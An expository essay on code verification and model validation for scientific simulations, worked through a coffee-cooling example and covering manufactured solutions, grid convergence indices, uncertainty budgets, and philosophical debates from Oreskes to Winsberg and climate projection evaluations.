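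It isn't obvious how closely the observed order has to match the theoretical one. Wu and Mitchell ask in *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms* whether a fourth-order method passes if its measured order is 3.95, or 3.89. The textbooks they quote advise against expecting agreement to more than two or three significant figures, which still leaves much to judgement.

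### Manufactured solutions

All these errors are differences from an exact solution, but exact solutions are scarce for the problems people most want to simulate. Even where one exists, it may not test the whole program. Roy's example is a fluid between two parallel plates, one of which is moving. The fluid's speed changes linearly from one plate to the other. The term for how motion spreads through the fluid depends on the curvature of this speed profile, so it is zero, and a programmer could code it wrongly and still get the right answer.

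With the *method of manufactured solutions*, the programmer avoids the problem by choosing a solution first and then changing the equation so that the solution satisfies it exactly.

Suppose we choose *x*(*t*) = 20 + *t*² for the coffee. This is absurd as physics, since the coffee would end up 120 degrees above room temperature after ten minutes, but the test concerns only the mathematics. The chosen function rises at a rate of 2*t*, whereas the cooling law would make it change at a rate of −0.1(20 + *t*²). The difference between the two is the *source term*:

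*s*(*t*) = 2*t* + 0.1(20 + *t*²)

If we add this term to the cooling law, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = −0.1*x* + *s*(*t*), and 20 + *t*² solves it exactly from a start of 20. The source term is like a heater under the cup that somebody has programmed to produce the chosen curve. The program needs one small addition:

new *x* = old *x* + *h* × (−0.1 × old *x* + *s*(*t*))

With steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 minutes, the code gives 113.49, 116.79 and 118.41 after ten minutes. The errors are 6.51, 3.21 and 1.59, which again roughly halve with each step, as they should. If the code contained 0.099 instead of 0.1, the answers would settle at about 120.4 instead of 120, and the errors would stop halving. The test works only if the programmer derives the source term from the intended model. Copying the constant from the faulty code would build the same mistake into the test.

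The chosen solution must also be one that the method cannot reproduce exactly. Euler's method reproduces a straight line such as 20 + *t* exactly at any step size, which leaves no error to measure. Roy recommends smooth functions, such as sines and exponentials, whose derivatives do not vanish. Errors can also cancel by chance and make the order look too high. In *Numerical scheme for solving the nonuniformly forced cubic and quintic Swift-Hohenberg equations* (2020), a second-order program showed an order of about 2 on one manufactured solution and about 4 on another, where errors cancelled.

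The procedure is much the same for large programs, except that they divide space as well as time. They compute values at the points of a grid, and the distance between points takes the place of the time step. Roy describes a test of two fluid dynamics codes, Premo and Wind, on the equations for a frictionless gas, using five grids from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. Both codes use second-order methods. The observed order approached 2 for Premo and seemed to settle slightly above 2 for Wind, where Roy thought a finer grid would give a clearer answer. The test also works on automatically generated code. *OpenSBLI* (2016) applied it to such programs using methods of order 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The only anomaly was at order 12, probably because the computer's rounding error exceeded the method's own very small error.

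The Sandia report *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* states that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. It can miss other mistakes, such as the one in the program that stops one step early. Roy adds that it generally cannot find mistakes that only make a program slow or likely to crash. The method also relies on smooth solutions, so the treatment of shock waves was still an open research problem in 2004. Because the programmer has to insert source terms, the method doesn't work on commercial programs that don't allow them.

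Practice has often fallen short of the theory. In 2012, Sandia National Laboratories had 186 verification tests for its solid mechanics code Sierra/SM, but no active tests of convergence. Most of the tests compared one numerical solution with one analytical solution, and the mistyped coffee program could easily pass such a test. Cox (2018), in *Solid Mechanics Code Verification*, also found that tests of the same code often converged badly because the reference solutions were inexact, which could lead people to wrongly blame the code.

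### Estimating the error in one answer

Solution verification starts after code verification, with a real problem whose exact answer nobody knows. The usual approach is to run the program at three step sizes and see how the answers change. Call the answers *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, from the finest step to the coarsest, with each step *r* times the one before. Then the observed order is

*p* = ln((*f*₃ − *f*₂) / (*f*₂ − *f*₁)) / ln *r*

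For the coffee cup, *f*₁ is 0.3632, *f*₂ is 0.3585 and *f*₃ is 0.3487. The difference between *f*₂ and *f*₃ is 0.0098 and the difference between *f*₁ and *f*₂ is 0.0047, which gives an order of 1.05 without using the exact answer.

If the error shrinks in this regular way, we can estimate where the answers are heading. *Richardson extrapolation* gives the estimate

*f*(exact) ≈ *f*₁ + (*f*₁ − *f*₂) / (*r*^*p* − 1)

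which here is 0.3677. The true value is 0.3679, so the estimate is over twenty times as accurate as the best of the three runs.

Modellers also need to report how far off the answer might be. Roache's *grid convergence index*, which he proposed in *Perspective*, turns the same quantities into an error band:

GCI = *F* × |(*f*₁ − *f*₂) / *f*₁| / (*r*^*p* − 1)

*F* is a safety factor. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, recommends 1.25 for a study with three or more grids and 3 for a study with two. The index for the finest coffee run is 1.5%, so the modeller can report an excess temperature of 21.8 ± 0.3 degrees. The exact answer, 22.07, is just inside that range.

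Roache wanted people to report refinement studies in a uniform way, because a modeller could otherwise make the change between two runs look tiny by barely refining the grid. Dividing by *r*^*p* − 1 corrects for this. The standard of comparison is the familiar case of doubling the grid with a second-order method, and the factor of 3 makes the index equal to the plain percentage change in that case.

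The tutorial's example is the air intake of a supersonic aircraft. The quantity of interest, pressure recovery, was 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on successively finer grids. The observed order of convergence was 1.79, against a theoretical 2, and the tutorial suggests shock waves and grid stretching among the likely reasons. Extrapolation gave 0.97130, with an error band of about 0.1%.

The tutorial then checks whether the grids are fine enough for the formulas to apply, by comparing the index for the two finer grids with the index for the two coarser ones. A ratio near 1, after allowing for the order, is meant to indicate that they are, and the result is 1.002. But when the order comes from the same three runs, the ratio reduces algebraically to *f*₁/*f*₂, so it will be near 1 whenever the two finest answers are close, whatever the reason. A fourth grid would be a much better check, although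 it may need much more computing. Halving the spacing in three dimensions, and the time step with it, takes about sixteen times as much.

Salas and Atkins also warn, in *On Problems Associated with Grid Convergence of Functionals*, that the order of accuracy a modeller works out from an overall quantity such as drag may be wrong. Such a quantity is calculated by adding up values over many points, which introduces its own error, and this can interact with the error in the values themselves.

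These checks cannot replace code verification, because they compare the program only with itself. If the coffee program has 0.099 in place of 0.1, the three-run formula still gives an observed order of 1.05. The results converge, but to a wrong value, which extrapolation puts at 0.3714.

### The paths nobody tests

So far the coffee program has only one path from start to finish. Real programs contain instructions like "if this is true, do that", and each one can double the number of paths. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, estimate that programs have about one such branch for every ten lines. A program of *M* lines with a branch every *N* lines has about 2^(*M*/*N*) paths, so a 1,000-line program has about 10³⁰. Testing them all at one per second would take about ten trillion times the age of the universe, and many scientific programs have more than 50,000 lines.

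Symons and Horner put the practical limit for testing every path through a program at about 300 lines. They give a program of that length roughly 10⁸ paths, but the figure should be 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Testing that many paths at one per second would take 34 years, so the real limit is a little lower. Symons and Horner conclude that nobody can know how errors are distributed in larger programs. They argue that automatic testing doesn't solve the problem because the testing program needs testing too.

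This conclusion seems too strong if it means that we learn little from tests. Different paths share most of their code, so a manufactured solution that exercises every term in the equations checks instructions that many other paths also use. A modeller also doesn't need to test every path. Symons and Horner's own example is an airbag controller, which doesn't need to be tested at more than 300 miles per hour. It does follow that the tests have to resemble the intended use, and that nobody can vouch for the code under untested conditions.

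Shared code is only limited comfort, though, because a line can work in one situation and fail in another. *Who Judges the Judge* (2023) examined 541,552 solutions to 939 programming problems, all of which had passed the tests on an online platform. For 43.4% of the problems, at least one accepted solution was wrong. The tests had run every line of the program in 88.2% of these wrong solutions. In 32.5% they had also caught every artificial bug that the researchers planted to measure the tests' strength. These were not scientific simulations, but they show why "our tests cover all the code" is weak evidence of correctness. (AI benchmarks that use tests to grade programs can go wrong in the same way.)

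Even a correct program may give different answers on different machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that results can vary with the programming language, the computer and the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. One cause is rounding, because a rounded total can depend on the order in which numbers are added, and that order can differ between compilers. Such differences affect only the last few digits in the coffee program, but in a chaotic system, like some versions of the driven pendulum, they grow until two computers give completely different positions for the pendulum.

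Symons and Horner report that nbody6, a widely used program that simulates bodies moving under gravity, had about 10,000 operations that mixed numbers of different precision in about 30,000 lines of code. Removing these operations changed the results. That change alone does not show which results were more accurate, or whether the difference was large enough to overturn anyone's conclusions.

Symons and Horner also describe a more alarming study by Les Hatton from 1997, of about 15 scientific programs with at least 50,000 lines each. The programs' results were reliable to one significant digit at most. In Symons and Horner's example, a nuclear reactor's coolant has to stay between 500 and 525 degrees Fahrenheit, but software with that precision could control it only to within about 100 degrees. Hatton's sample was small and is now old, so it doesn't show how accurate any particular program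 is today. The study is still a good reason to ask for an error band before trusting a result to three decimal places.

### What a proof establishes

Tests check particular cases, but a mathematical proof can cover every case. Proving a program correct requires a *specification*, which is an exact statement of what the program has to do, and a proof that the program satisfies it. In a machine-checked proof, another program confirms every step.

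For the coffee cup, the specification might require the program to apply Euler's recipe the right number of times. Proving this would rule out stopping one step early, for every step size and starting temperature. A more ambitious specification might require the printed number always to be within a certain distance of 60*e*^(−0.1*t*), for all steps of up to one minute. Proving that would settle both code verification and solution verification, if the proof also dealt with rounding. Wu and Mitchell describe a tool called Gappa that helps with such proofs for C programs, although it required carefully rewriting the code by hand.

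A related technique, *model checking*, searches the states a system can reach for any that break the specification. It needs no equations, so it suits rule-based models, which may have no order of accuracy to measure. *A Verification Framework for Component Based Modeling and Simulation* (Mahmood, 2013) uses it to check a simulation of field artillery assembled from separate components. *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019) reports that engineers have used model checking on hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states. In one case, it revealed design errors in a control system for protecting buildings from earthquakes, some of which would have made the buildings less earthquake-resistant.

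Symons and Horner think all such methods have a limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Symons and Horner offer a separate argument that applies to any program that has to do arithmetic. The basic axioms of arithmetic are true of infinitely many different mathematical structures, not just the ordinary numbers. If full verification means checking the program against each structure, and each check takes some time, nobody could ever finish.

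I doubt this second argument adds much. Symons and Horner themselves discuss the objection that programmers do not have these exotic structures in mind when they ask for arithmetic.

A single proof can also cover infinitely many cases, just as a proof about triangles covers every triangle, so nobody has to check the structures one by one. Turing's result is firmer, but it rules out only a procedure that works for *every* program. People can still prove things about a particular program, such as the coffee program, which plainly stops after ten steps.

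In practice, a proof is also limited because it shows only that the code matches its specification. If the person who writes the specification puts 0.01 where the model has 0.1, a program with the same mistake will pass, and the proof will still be sound. The program will also run as proved only if the compiler and the machine carry out the instructions correctly. Even then, the proof can't show whether real coffee obeys Newton's law of cooling.

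Sornette and colleagues quote a group of astrophysicists who wrote that tests can "only determine for certain that a code is not working properly". A simulation can therefore reasonably be called error-free only in the limited sense that people have looked for mistakes with tests capable of finding them and have estimated the remaining numerical error. For the coffee cup, this means giving an answer of 21.8 degrees with a band of 0.3, and showing that the program's error halves when the step size is halved, on both a real and a manufactured problem, and that its answers are too low by the amount the theory implies. That last check is needed to rule out a program that stops one step early.

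## How is a model shown to match real instances?

With very short time steps, a verified program calculates that the coffee will be 22.1 degrees above room temperature after ten minutes. Verification shows only that the model implies this figure. Someone has to measure a real cup to find out whether it is near that temperature. They also have to decide how closely, and in what ways, the model should resemble the cup. Philosophers and engineers have set very different standards for this.

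### What has to match

S. D. Norton and Frederick Suppe set the strictest standard in *Why Atmospheric Modeling Is Good Science* (2001). They regarded simulations as experiments, and held that a simulation is valid only if the target system, the model and the computer share a structure, through a relation they call *realization*. Roughly, if the target is a cup of coffee, each state of the coffee has to correspond to a state of the model and a state of the computer, and all three have to move through their corresponding states in step. If they do, reading the computer's output is like reading an instrument attached to the coffee.

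Few real simulations could meet this standard. The coffee program doesn't, because its steps produce temperatures that differ from the equation's, and the equation itself ignores evaporation. Larger programs often depart from their targets on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that climate models cannot represent processes smaller than a grid cell, such as the formation of individual clouds. Modellers replace these processes with simple formulas, such as one that links a cell's average cloudiness to its average humidity, even though the two have no exact relationship. Some of the numbers in these formulas correspond to nothing in the atmosphere. A strict reading of realization would exclude such a model however well it predicted rainfall.

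A weaker requirement is that the model resemble its target in particular respects and to a particular degree. A model of a cup of coffee might meet it by matching the coffee's average temperature to within two degrees, even if it is wrong about the currents in the liquid. This requirement is much more realistic, but somebody still has to decide which respects matter.

In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) makes that choice depend on what the model is for. Parker counts a model as adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. One example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. The model's purpose is to predict whether the surge at certain places on the US coast will exceed a hazardous level within 48 hours. The type of use includes the forecasters at the National Hurricane Center,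 the method they follow, and ordinary conditions such as a climate like today's and computers that have power.

Adequacy therefore depends on more than the relation between a model and its target. A very accurate surge model would be useless to the forecasters if it took three days to run. A less accurate model can also be the better tool. Parker mentions modellers who leave out a process they know is at work so that they can see how much it contributes to the target's behaviour.

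The purpose can also include getting the right answer for roughly the right reasons. The reasons may not matter to someone who only wants to know when to drink the coffee, but they should matter a lot if that person plans to use the same program for other cups.

### The comparison

Suppose a modeller estimates a cup's cooling constant from readings taken with the lid on, and gets 0.1, give or take 0.003. The modeller then wants to predict the temperature of the same cup without a lid. Ten minutes after pouring, a thermometer in the open cup shows 19.0 degrees above room temperature. (These measurements are invented.) This reading wasn't used in the calibration, so it can test the prediction.

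Engineers have a standard way to judge the result. In ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, *S* is the simulated value, *D* is the measured value, and the comparison error is

*E* = *S* − *D*

Here *E* is 22.1 − 19.0, or 3.1 degrees. To interpret this number, we need to know what went into it. The simulated value differs from the true temperature because of errors in the model, in the numerical solution and in the inputs. The measured value differs from it because of measurement error. When we subtract one from the other, the true temperature cancels out:

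*E* = model error + numerical error + input error − measurement error

The modeller wants to know the model error. Nobody knows the exact size of the other errors, but the modeller can estimate how large each is likely to be, usually as a standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the possible errors.

| Source | Basis of the estimate | Effect on the comparison (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
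| Numerical solution | Very short steps | 0.05 |
| Cooling constant | 0.1, give or take 0.003 | 0.65 |
| Starting temperature | 60, give or take 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Measurement | Thermometer's accuracy and position in the cup | 0.40 |

If these errors are independent, they will partly cancel on average, so we combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root:

*u*(val) = √(0.05² + 0.65² + 0.18² + 0.40²) ≈ 0.8

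If the errors also follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, there is a 95% probability that the model error lies within *E* ± 2*u*(val). For the coffee, this range is 3.1 ± 1.6 degrees, or 1.5 to 4.7 degrees. Zero is well outside the range, so the model predicts too high a temperature for this cup.

The calculation doesn't show what is wrong with the model. Evaporation is the most likely cause, because the lid prevented most of it during calibration. The modeller could check by putting the lid back on and taking new readings. If the discrepancy disappears, the modeller would then add evaporation to the model and repeat the comparison. ASME works through a similar case, a heat exchanger made of a tube with fins. It makes the comparison first with a simple model, then with one that includes how well heat crosses the joint between fin and tube.

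Whether a detectable model error matters depends on the tolerance, which the modeller should have set beforehand. If the tolerance is five degrees, the whole range from 1.5 to 4.7 is acceptable, and the model is good enough despite being wrong. If it is one degree, the model fails. If it is two degrees, the result is unclear, and the modeller needs a better measurement or a better value for the cooling constant.

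A model should not pass merely because the range includes zero, since a more uncertain measurement widens the range and makes it more likely to include zero. If the thermometer's uncertainty were three degrees, the range would run from about −3 to 9, and the modeller could truthfully report that the model was consistent with the data. For simple cases, the US National Academies describe a more useful test, which is to check whether the difference between model and measurement is greater than the tolerance. If the modeller has to show that the whole range lies within the tolerance, a bad thermometer makes the test harder to pass.

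Another source of uncertainty the National Academies list is that modellers may be able to run a program only a limited number of times. This hardly affects the coffee cup, but a climate modeller can't try thousands of values for every uncertain input, as someone with a ten-line program can.

All this concerns one temperature at one time. ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026) describes the method as a comparison for a specified variable at a specified validation point. A newer standard in the same series combines many comparisons, such as readings at different times or places, into one overall assessment. It allows for errors that several readings share. This is important because ten readings from one badly calibrated thermometer may all be wrong by the same amount, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent readings. Neither standard makes a test at ten minutes into a test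 at an hour. (What anyone can claim about conditions without data is a question for the next section.)

Keeping test data separate also takes discipline. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, discuss a scheme some hydrologists proposed for groundwater models, in which the modeller tunes the model to one part of the data and then compares its output with the other. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the second comparison typically goes badly, so the modeller adjusts the model further until it fits both parts. All the data have then been used for calibration, and none are left to test the model. They suggest calling the result "forced empirical adequacy".

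### Why a worse program can fit better

The comparison above used very short time steps. The cruder program from earlier, with one-minute steps, gives 20.9 degrees, only 1.9 degrees from the measurement. The less accurate program therefore appears to match the real cup better, and even longer steps improve the match further.

| Step (minutes) | Program's answer | Difference from the measured 19.0 | Numerical error |
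|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 22.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.5 | 2.5 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 20.9 | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 19.7 | 0.7 | −2.4 |
| 2.5 | 19.0 | 0.0 | −3.1 |

With steps of two and a half minutes, the program agrees with the thermometer to a tenth of a degree, but the model is no more accurate than before. Leaving out evaporation makes the predicted temperature about 3.1 degrees too high, and the coarse steps make it 3.1 degrees too low, so the two errors cancel. With the lid back on, the coffee should be at about 22.1 degrees after ten minutes, but the program will still give 19.0.

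A modeller who set a tolerance of two degrees and looked only at the differences would accept the one-minute program and might reject the accurate one. A modeller who calculated the range for the model error but left out the numerical error would get 0.3 to 3.5 degrees. The middle of that range is 1.9, so the model would seem much better than it is.

The one-minute program is less misleading if the modeller reports its numerical uncertainty honestly. If this is about one degree, the combined uncertainty rises to about 1.3, and the range for the model error becomes −0.7 to 4.5 degrees. This range includes the correct value of 3.1, but it also includes zero, so the test can no longer show that anything is wrong with the model. Shorter steps would reduce the numerical uncertainty enough to settle whether the model is wrong, and for a cup of coffee they take almost no extra computing time.

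Verification must therefore come first. Once a refinement study has shown that the numerical error is small, the modeller can learn something about the model by comparing its results with real data.

### Can agreement prove a model right?

Oreskes and colleagues argue that agreement with fresh measurements can't establish that a model is true, even if the modeller has done everything properly, and that nothing could establish this for a model of a natural system.

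Oreskes and colleagues argue that natural systems are always *open*, meaning that a prediction can fail because of something outside the model even if everything in the model is correct. They give the example of someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the person's mother has died. The promise was sincere, but it didn't allow for every circumstance. Oreskes and colleagues accept that mathematical parts of a program can be verified, because mathematics is a closed system.

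Suppose the visitor finds the author at home and concludes that it is raining. This is also a mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent, since the author may have stayed in to finish the paper. A modeller makes the same mistake by reasoning that a correct model would predict 19.0 degrees, the thermometer shows 19.0 degrees, so the model is correct.

A model's inputs can also be hard to measure. A groundwater model requires values for how easily water flows through blocks of rock that may be metres or kilometres across, but hydrologists usually measure this on much smaller samples and in only a few places. More drilling would help up to a point, but closely spaced holes can change how the water flows. Oreskes and colleagues remark that to know these quantities perfectly "would be to mine out the region being modeled".

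Different models can also fit the same data. Before geologists accepted plate tectonics, they knew that Africa and South America had similar fossil animals. Some took this as evidence that the continents had drifted apart, but land bridges that had since disappeared seemed to explain the fossils equally well.

The coffee cup has the same problem. The modeller can repair the model in at least two simple ways so that it gives 19.0 degrees after ten minutes. One is to raise the cooling constant from 0.1 to 0.115, and another is to keep it at 0.1 and add a steady loss of 0.49 degrees per minute for evaporation. The reading at ten minutes can't distinguish between these repairs, but after twenty minutes the models give 6.0 and 3.9 degrees, so a second reading easily could. It might also rule out both, since real evaporation slows down as the coffee cools. Good modellers therefore look for measurements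 for which rival models predict different values, though these can only rule out rivals that someone has thought of.

Norton and Suppe, writing partly in reply to Oreskes and colleagues, pointed out that scientists use models throughout their work. Raw readings mean little until somebody interprets them with a model, often with assumptions to fill the gaps. Oreskes and colleagues had made a similar observation and accepted that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis. Norton and Suppe concluded that simulation is in no worse a position than the rest of science, but Oreskes and colleagues wanted modellers to stop using words that suggest proof.

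Sornette and colleagues reply that such impossibility claims have little practical value, because scientists usually want approximate answers on a large scale. Physicists developed the laws of thermodynamics by ignoring most of what individual molecules do. Likewise, predicting the coffee's temperature to within two degrees does not require a true and complete account of the cup.

Validation for a stated purpose and tolerance doesn't try to prove a model true, which seems to answer the claim that validation is impossible. Parker argues that even *confirmation*, the word Oreskes and colleagues preferred, is misleading. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so there is little sense in gathering evidence that the whole model is true. People who think they have confirmed "the model" may also trust it on questions that nobody has tested.

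Oreskes and colleagues anticipated part of this reply when writing about models that would help decide whether nuclear waste could be stored safely at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. One group working on the problem asked only that a model be good enough to help decide whether the site met federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues questioned whether the regulations themselves were adequate. They also pointed out that if the data were too poor to meet a performance standard, somebody could relax the standard until the model passed. A definition of validation that mentions a purpose and a tolerance doesn't prevent this, but it does make both public, so that other people can object to them.

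They also had evidence that a model can fit past data well and still predict poorly. A review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened found that none of the models had predicted accurately. Some of the modellers had calibrated on short records that missed much of the natural variation, and others had misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate changes in conditions. Five studies can't establish how often groundwater models fail, but they show that the worry was practical as well as logical.

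Oreskes and colleagues thought that agreement with data supports a model by degrees, and that the support grows with the number and variety of observations. Oreskes's later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, recommends evaluating models by their short-term output and advises scientists to avoid definite predictions about the distant future.

The emphasis on testing under varied conditions conflicts with a narrow reading of adequacy for purpose. The Yucca Mountain group argued that testing a model under conditions irrelevant to the regulations was wasteful and could lead people to reject a serviceable model. Oreskes and colleagues replied that success in varied conditions supports the ideas behind a model, and that failures reveal its limits. Sornette and colleagues also give weight to how new an experiment is compared with earlier ones. The coffee cup example supports this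 view, because the two-and-a-half-minute program would match any number of open cups at ten minutes but fail on a single cup with a lid.

### Can modellers keep the two checks apart?

The advice to verify first assumes that the model stays fixed while the modeller checks the calculation, but Eric Winsberg thinks that it often doesn't. In his account of climate modelling, as Pronskikh describes it, scientists start with a model based on well-established physics, turn it into a form that a computer can handle, and compare the output with observations. If the two disagree, the scientists change either the model or the method of calculation, guided partly by physical intuition, and try again. They eventually accept the combination that works.

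A standard example is the *Arakawa operator*, which the philosopher Johannes Lenhard has discussed. In the mid-1950s, the meteorologist Norman Phillips produced a simulation of the atmosphere with realistic large-scale winds, but it broke down after a few weeks of simulated weather. Shorter time steps did not fix this. In the 1960s, Akio Arakawa found a new way to calculate one part of the equations that kept such simulations stable. His method worked partly by conserving kinetic energy, although friction in the real atmosphere turns some of that energy into heat.

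The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to support Winsberg's view that the success of such a simulation is due to the model and the method of calculation together.

Pronskikh replies that programmers can check whether they have coded an equation correctly even if the equation is physically unrealistic. This is true, but it applies only to code verification. Winsberg's doubts are mainly about solution verification, which needs a definite set of equations whose true solution the program is supposed to approximate.

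The Arakawa operator may not be the best example for Winsberg's case, though. The idealised equations for frictionless flow also conserve kinetic energy, so a method that conserves it is arguably a more faithful way to solve them. Whether frictionless air is a good model of the atmosphere is a question for validation.

The cloud formulas in climate models are a more serious difficulty. Scientists tune such a formula for grid cells of a certain size. If they halve the size of the cells to check the numerical error, the main calculation may now include some of what the formula stood for, and the formula may need to change. The refinement study for the coffee worked because its equation stayed the same as the steps got shorter. When the equations change with the grid, there may be no fixed solution for the answers to approach.

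In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss defend the distinction between verification and validation. They agree with Winsberg that the two activities are not distinct in practice, but argue that we can still ask separately whether the output is close enough to the solution of the equations and whether the equations represent the target. When mathematicians use computers to study fractals, for instance, only the first question arises, because they don't need to represent anything in the world.

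Frigg and Reiss think the answers matter even when a simulation reproduces the data. Scientists usually want to apply the simulation where they have no data, and two mistakes that happened to cancel out before may not cancel out there.

Frigg and Reiss also claim that closeness to the true solution is a purely mathematical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that scientists often can't answer it by mathematics alone and have to rely partly on how well the whole simulation matches the world. Frigg and Reiss concede much of this. They describe the problem as a version of the *Duhem problem*, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who observed that an experiment tests a whole group of assumptions together, so when a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't show which assumption to blame. If scientists can solve a model exactly on paper, a failure points to the model's assumptions, but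 with a simulation the method of calculation may be at fault instead. Frigg and Reiss accept that this difficulty is new to scientific modelling and has no general solution.

Pronskikh thinks the Duhem problem is a reason to work harder at keeping the checks separate. He proposes building large simulations from smaller models and testing each level on its own data. A meteorologist would verify a model of individual clouds and validate it against observations of clouds, then put it inside a model of a weather front and compare that model with observations of fronts. If the larger model fails, the meteorologist may adjust the rest of it, but not the cloud model. The same rule applies to a physicist who simulates how a particle beam heats part of an accelerator. Changing the model of the atomic nucleus might improve the match for that one component, but would probably make the program less accurate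 for other beams and materials.

Pronskikh admits that tuning everything together may fit the available data better, but he expects models tuned separately to do better on other data. He also concedes that modellers can't always separate the levels. His argument is persuasive for particle physics, where other experiments can test the smaller models on their own. It is less persuasive for clouds if a cloud model that works by itself has to change once it is inside a coarser grid.

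His other recommendation, to simulate the same target with several different models, needs some care. Agreement between models with different assumptions is somewhat reassuring, but two models of an open cup that both leave out evaporation will agree and be wrong. Sornette and colleagues quote a warning from engineers at Sandia National Laboratories that comparing codes as a form of validation is "improper and dangerous", but they accept testing a simple model against a more detailed one if the detailed model has been validated against the real world.

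When modellers can't separate the equations from the method of calculation, they can still validate the combination, including its step size and tuned constants. But the result applies only to that combination. The coffee program with two-and-a-half-minute steps could pass a test on the temperature of open cups at ten minutes, and someone who needed only that temperature could reasonably use it. The test would give them no reason to trust the program if they put a lid on the cup or shortened the steps.

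## What can be claimed when there are few or no real instances to compare with?

Validating the coffee model was easy because anyone can put a thermometer in a cup. Nobody can yet measure the temperature of the atmosphere in the 2090s, and no engineer may deliberately damage a crewed spacecraft to see whether it survives re-entry. People most want simulations in cases like these, where there is little to validate them against.

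Eric Winsberg made this problem part of his account of simulation in 2001. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described the inferences behind simulation results as *downward*, *motley* and *autonomous*. They are downward because they usually start from accepted theory and work towards particular events, whereas philosophers of science had mostly studied inferences from observations to theories. They are motley because they combine theory with tuned formulas, approximations, mathematical tricks, fictions, and trial and error. They are autonomous because comparison with observation can't fully justify the results, which often stand in for observations that nobody can make.

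Frigg and Reiss objected that models worked out on paper can have each of the three features. Winsberg replied that having all three at once is new. The combination does seem to cause the difficulty, because theory alone might need little further checking, but the other ingredients need a lot, and the data for checking them are missing.

Parker pointed out that Winsberg's account fits physics better than the social sciences, because models of people often have no established theory to start from. Some also have no real target system. Giuseppe Primiero argues that validation in such fields has to mean comparison with an *intended* system, which supports a much weaker claim than comparison with a system that exists.

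### Testing the parts and relying on theory

Pronskikh's advice to test the parts of a simulation separately is also useful when nobody can observe the whole target. For instance, climate modellers run the atmospheric part of a model alone, with prescribed sea temperatures, sea ice, sunlight and ozone, and check whether the average weather and its variability look realistic. Realistic results are evidence for the atmospheric part under those conditions.

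Testing the parts of a climate model separately doesn't show that they will work together. When the planet warms, sea ice melts and exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight and causes more warming. If a modeller fixes the ice cover in advance instead of letting the model calculate it, the test can't reveal errors in this feedback, and such feedbacks largely determine how much the planet will warm.

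Well-tested theory can sometimes take the place of data, as it did for Parker's imaginary astrophysicist Sarah. As Parker explains, the known planets and other bodies have long moved much as Newton's theory predicts, and one more distant planet would be a case of the same kind. This reasoning works if the new case is within the range where the theory has succeeded and if theory supplies nearly everything in the program. A climate model meets the second condition only in part, because the physics of moving air is well established but the formulas for clouds are partly guesswork.

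Parker admits that few cases are as favourable as Sarah's, because the target is often remote, complex or poorly understood, or the question concerns conditions unlike any seen so far.

### Five decades of warming projections

Modellers can also test a program on the past, usually with a *hindcast*, in which they run the program to see whether it reproduces events that have already happened. However, they may have tuned the program with those events in mind. Old forecasts avoid this problem because they were made before the data were available.

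*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, the earliest from 1970, with the warming observed after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four projected too much warming and three too little. The paper excluded a 2007 projection from the main analysis because ten years of data left too much uncertainty.

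A projection can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with physics. It depends on an assumption about future *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences, and climate scientists can't be expected to predict how much coal people will burn. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, of the warming relative to the change in forcing:

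implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. In an invented example, a modeller expected forcing to rise by 1 watt per square metre and projected 0.6 degrees of warming, but forcing rose by only 0.75 and the world warmed by 0.45 degrees. The projected warming was a third too high, yet both pairs of numbers give 2.2 degrees of warming per doubling, so the model's physics matched the observed response.

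By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five that had failed the first comparison passed the second, and one that had passed the first failed the second. The table shows some of the projections, labelled by author and year.

| Projection | Warming over time | Warming relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | Consistent | Too high |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | Too low | Too low |
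| Nordhaus, 1977 | Too high | Consistent |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario B | Too high | Consistent |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario C | Too low | Too high |

Mitchell's projection got the temperature right because two errors offset each other, much as in the coffee program with coarse steps. It assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly to a change in forcing, which ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat and made the model too sensitive. But it left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. Several other projections from the 1970s had the same two faults. RealClimate (2019), a website written by climate scientists, calls the success of the most accurate early projection, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous".

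Scenario C has a different problem. It used the same model as scenario B but assumed that forcing would stay roughly constant after 2000. The second comparison treats warming as proportional to forcing, an approximation that fails when the assumed forcing is so different from the actual forcing.

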